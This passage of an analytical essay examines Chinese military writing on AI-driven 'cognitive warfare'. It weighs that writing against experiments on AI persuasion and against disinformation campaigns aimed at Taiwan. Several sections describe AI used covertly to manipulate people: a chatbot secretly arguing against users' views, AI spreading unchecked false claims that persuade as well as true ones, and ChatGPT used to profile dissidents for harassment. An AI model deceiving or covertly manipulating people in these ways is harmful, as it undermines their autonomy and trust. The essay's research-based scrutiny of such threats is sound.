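In October 2018 four engineers at Base 311, the PLA's psychological warfare unit, published an article on the equipment needed for cognitive domain operations. They discussed Facebook, Twitter and the messaging app LINE, but conceded that the PLA had "little research on the technology and equipment" for such operations on mainstream social networks. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga's summary, they wanted better data analysis, language processing and deep learning so that the PLA could synthesise voices, spread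 propaganda, plant subliminal messages and track users' moods. Their admission is credible because they belonged to the unit that would carry out these operations, although engineers who want new equipment have a reason to stress what is missing.

In June 2019 Li Bicheng, a computer scientist at Huaqiao University in Fujian, and two co-authors proposed that the PLA replace "sockpuppets" (false online identities) with software that writes posts, adapts them and picks the best time and method for releasing them together. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reports that the authors included Base 311 personnel.

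By 2022 Chinese scholars were writing about "algorithmic cognitive warfare" (算法认知战), the use of personal data and algorithms, including those that rank social media posts, to influence particular people and groups. The title of Zhang Zhiwei's PLA Daily article that year, roughly "Cognitive Domain Operations from the Perspective of Intelligentization", joins two subjects that Shi's known texts keep apart. SCSP, a US think tank that reviewed this literature, cites Zhang and Cai Cuihong as describing algorithms as "controllers", "gatekeepers" and makers of "information cocoons", in which people meet only views like their own. Cai also pointed to Cambridge Analytica, the scandal over political campaigns' use of data from millions of Facebook profiles, as proof that algorithms can sway politics.

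Chen Changxiao and colleagues at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan went into the most detail. Their 2023 article divides an operation into six stages, in which algorithms profile an audience, win its attention, make chosen issues look naturally popular and sort people into like-minded groups, which the operator then steers and monitors. In *The evolution and development trends of cognitive domain operations*, Chen, Li Hao and colleagues (2024) present this as the latest form of an old practice that earlier relied on psychological stratagems and mass-media propaganda. They expect AI to "shape the adversary's thoughts and cognition without them knowing", in SCSP's translation.

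None of these authors is known to cite Zeng and Shi. The closest link is that the 2014 book and the Base 311 article both treat subliminal messaging as a key technology. The articles from Base 311, Li Bicheng's team and Chen's team (2024) also all appeared in 国防科技, a journal published by Shi's university. Their authors may well have known Shi's work, but publishing in that journal does not show that they drew on it.

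A grant from the military section of China's National Social Science Fund supported Chen's 2024 article. RAND treats government funding as a sign of official interest, and by that test the article is better evidence of such interest than anything Shi is known to have written. But official interest does not show that the PLA has the ability, and SCSP warns that the PLA's capabilities often fall well short of its theories. SCSP also finds it unclear whether the PLA can fully use the techniques these authors propose.

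### Persuasion in open conversation

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can change minds. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

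The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They also chose the issues and had paid time to research them.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
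| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the shift.

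False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. This helps propagandists, who can produce claims quickly without checking them.

AI also changed what people did with small sums of money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

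But the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. If effects fade this fast, an attacker in the decades-long contest that Zeng and Shi imagined would need to reach the same people repeatedly to sustain them. The experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

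### Persuasion the target does not notice

Covert influence matters most for mind superiority because few people would sit through a conversation with someone they knew worked for a hostile army, and those who did would discount what they heard. Chen's team says AI will influence people without their noticing, as Zeng and Shi thought older media did.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this promise directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

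Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. (Hackenburg's points are instead steps on a scale of agreement.) Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

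The weak result could mean that covert arguments are not very persuasive, or that the subject rarely came up. An attacker could have the chatbot raise it more often, but a chatbot that kept bringing up one economic policy would soon look suspicious.

"Covert" can also mean arguing openly while hiding who is speaking, as when a Chinese operator poses as a Taiwanese voter. Hackenburg's experiments are the better guide to that case, because participants heard open arguments without being told whether a person or a machine was making them. The operator could in principle get the larger effect, but would have to keep an unpaid stranger talking for 15 minutes.

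That is hard even for a domestic campaign. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one in the 2026 US midterm elections that sent voters text messages from AI chatbots. Only 1.7 per cent replied. At that rate, an operator who contacts 100,000 people gets 1,700 conversations. Even if each conversation moved the recipient by 13 points, the average across all 100,000 would move by about 0.2 points. A shift of that size could decide only a very close vote.

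The two studies leave much of the Chinese argument untested. Participants discussed policies and a charity, which matter less to most people than their national identity or their willingness to fight. None of them was a commander under pressure. The researchers did not use forged videos or change what appeared in anyone's social media feed, and eight weeks is short compared with the years over which a skewed feed might influence people. An operator who controls a popular platform might therefore achieve more than these results suggest, while a foreign operator facing hostile audiences and rival messages might achieve less.

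### Tailored messages

Chen's team relies on personal data to fit each message to its target, but experiments have found little benefit from such tailoring. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI. All four changed attitudes, but messages tailored to the individual did little better than one generic message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a similar finding from a British study of more than 42,000 people and 19 language models. Packing answers with facts made the models more persuasive, while adapting answers to a person's attitudes and demographics had little effect. These findings make Cai's reading of Cambridge Analytica look doubtful.

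Chen's team could reply that they want to respond to a target's psychological state at the moment a message arrives, which age, sex and party preference do not capture. These experiments do not rule out such targeting, but it would take far more data. According to SCSP, authors in this field hope to use shopping histories and travel habits, much of which an operator would have to buy or steal.

Personal data can also be used to pick targets for harassment, which can silence people without changing their minds. SCSP cites a 2024 OpenAI report that "Spamouflage", an operation the US government has linked to Chinese law enforcement, used ChatGPT to analyse posts by Chinese dissidents abroad whom it wanted to harass.

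### The record against Taiwan

Taiwan is the best place to look for real effects because China has targeted it for years. Taiwan's government accused China of interfering in the November 2018 local elections through traditional and social media. Unnamed Taiwanese security officials blamed the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which then included Base 311. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that the base's engineers published their article just as the interference was growing. Other researchers suspected Party departments or private contractors, so even the PLA's role is uncertain.

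The Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing opposes, lost heavily in 2018 but won the presidency in 2020 and 2024. Many things decide elections, so none of these results measures Chinese influence, but the victories are hard to reconcile with anything close to Chinese control of Taiwanese opinion.

When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Taiwan's defence ministry counted 272 false items from China in about a week. Naganuma reports that 241 of them appeared after Chinese military exercises began, and that nearly half of the 272 were meant to unsettle troops and civilians. One was a false report that Beijing was evacuating its citizens from Taiwan. Another was a doctored photograph that seemed to show a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate close to the coast.

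Naganuma concludes from such cases that the PLA has moved from theory to practice. The cases support that, but they include no measure of what Taiwanese people believed before and after. The available signs point to a limited effect. Fact-checkers exposed the forgeries within days, and observers in Taiwan recognised the campaign partly because it used mainland Mandarin, which differs from the language people use on the island.

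Chinese operators seem to have adapted. Researchers in Taiwan, cited by SCSP, saw more anonymous accounts during the 2024 elections, with stories about living costs and corruption instead of openly ideological ones. This fits the advice that Chinese media scholar Fang Xingdong gave in 2022 after watching Ukraine do better than Russia on social media. It also fits the weaker reading of Zeng and Shi, in which foreign influence exploits grievances that people already have.

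The volume has grown since. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted over 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information from China in the first nine months of 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). That is about 9,000 a day, an increase of roughly 48 per cent. According to Rappler's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of elections* (2026), the bureau said that Beijing starts stories in state media, then spreads them through troll networks and public relations firms using fake accounts and AI-generated videos.

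These figures measure effort, since a post that nobody reads counts as much as one that a million people share. Part of the rise may come from better detection. "Disputed" is also a broad category, and a security agency has reasons to stress the threat. To show a change in opinion, researchers would have to survey the same people over time and compare those who saw the material with those who did not. Even then, people who follow pro-Beijing pages may already have agreed with them.

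Experts told Chew (2026), in *Tackling doubt and distrust*, that disinformation can erode trust in the democratic system even if it has no direct effect on how people vote. This loss of trust would suit Beijing, but it is difficult to trace to Beijing alone, because once people know that fake accounts are common, local politicians can use the suspicion against each other. In October 2026, for example, a Taiwanese politician insinuated that online supporters of a rival party's candidate for mayor of Taipei were paid propagandists.

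### Language and attention

Analysts disagree about what has held China back. Naganuma stresses the language barrier. If the PLA uses generative AI to write convincingly in other languages, or succeeds in spreading deepfakes, its operations will become considerably harder to counter. Russia has had the same language problem in the Nordic and Baltic countries, where clumsy machine translation made its state media easy to recognize, so it concentrated on Russian speakers.

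Operators are already trying to solve this problem. A team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found part of an AI prompt in a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. The prompt asked for a version for Taiwanese readers in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) recounts that someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it stayed in the editing history. Although AI had removed one clue to the text's origin, the prompt carelessly left in the post was another. Operators also still use older methods. A network from China that Meta described in March 2026 seems to have relied on manual work, disguised its location and spent $15,000 on advertisements.

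Simon and Tadepalli think attention is the bigger obstacle. Fluent text helps an operator avoid detection, but it doesn't make anyone read it. Cost estimates that Simon quotes support this. When the expense of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but modest, given that AI makes the writing itself almost free.

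Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's 2024 report, its first on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. Models have improved greatly since then, so the report is weak evidence about what an operator could do now. It also covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and undetected ones may be better.

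Naganuma's warning is strongest on this last point, because fluent AI text would make operations harder to find and count. But if a hidden campaign were changing what many Taiwanese believe, opinion surveys should still show a shift that other events could not explain, and none of these analysts reports one.
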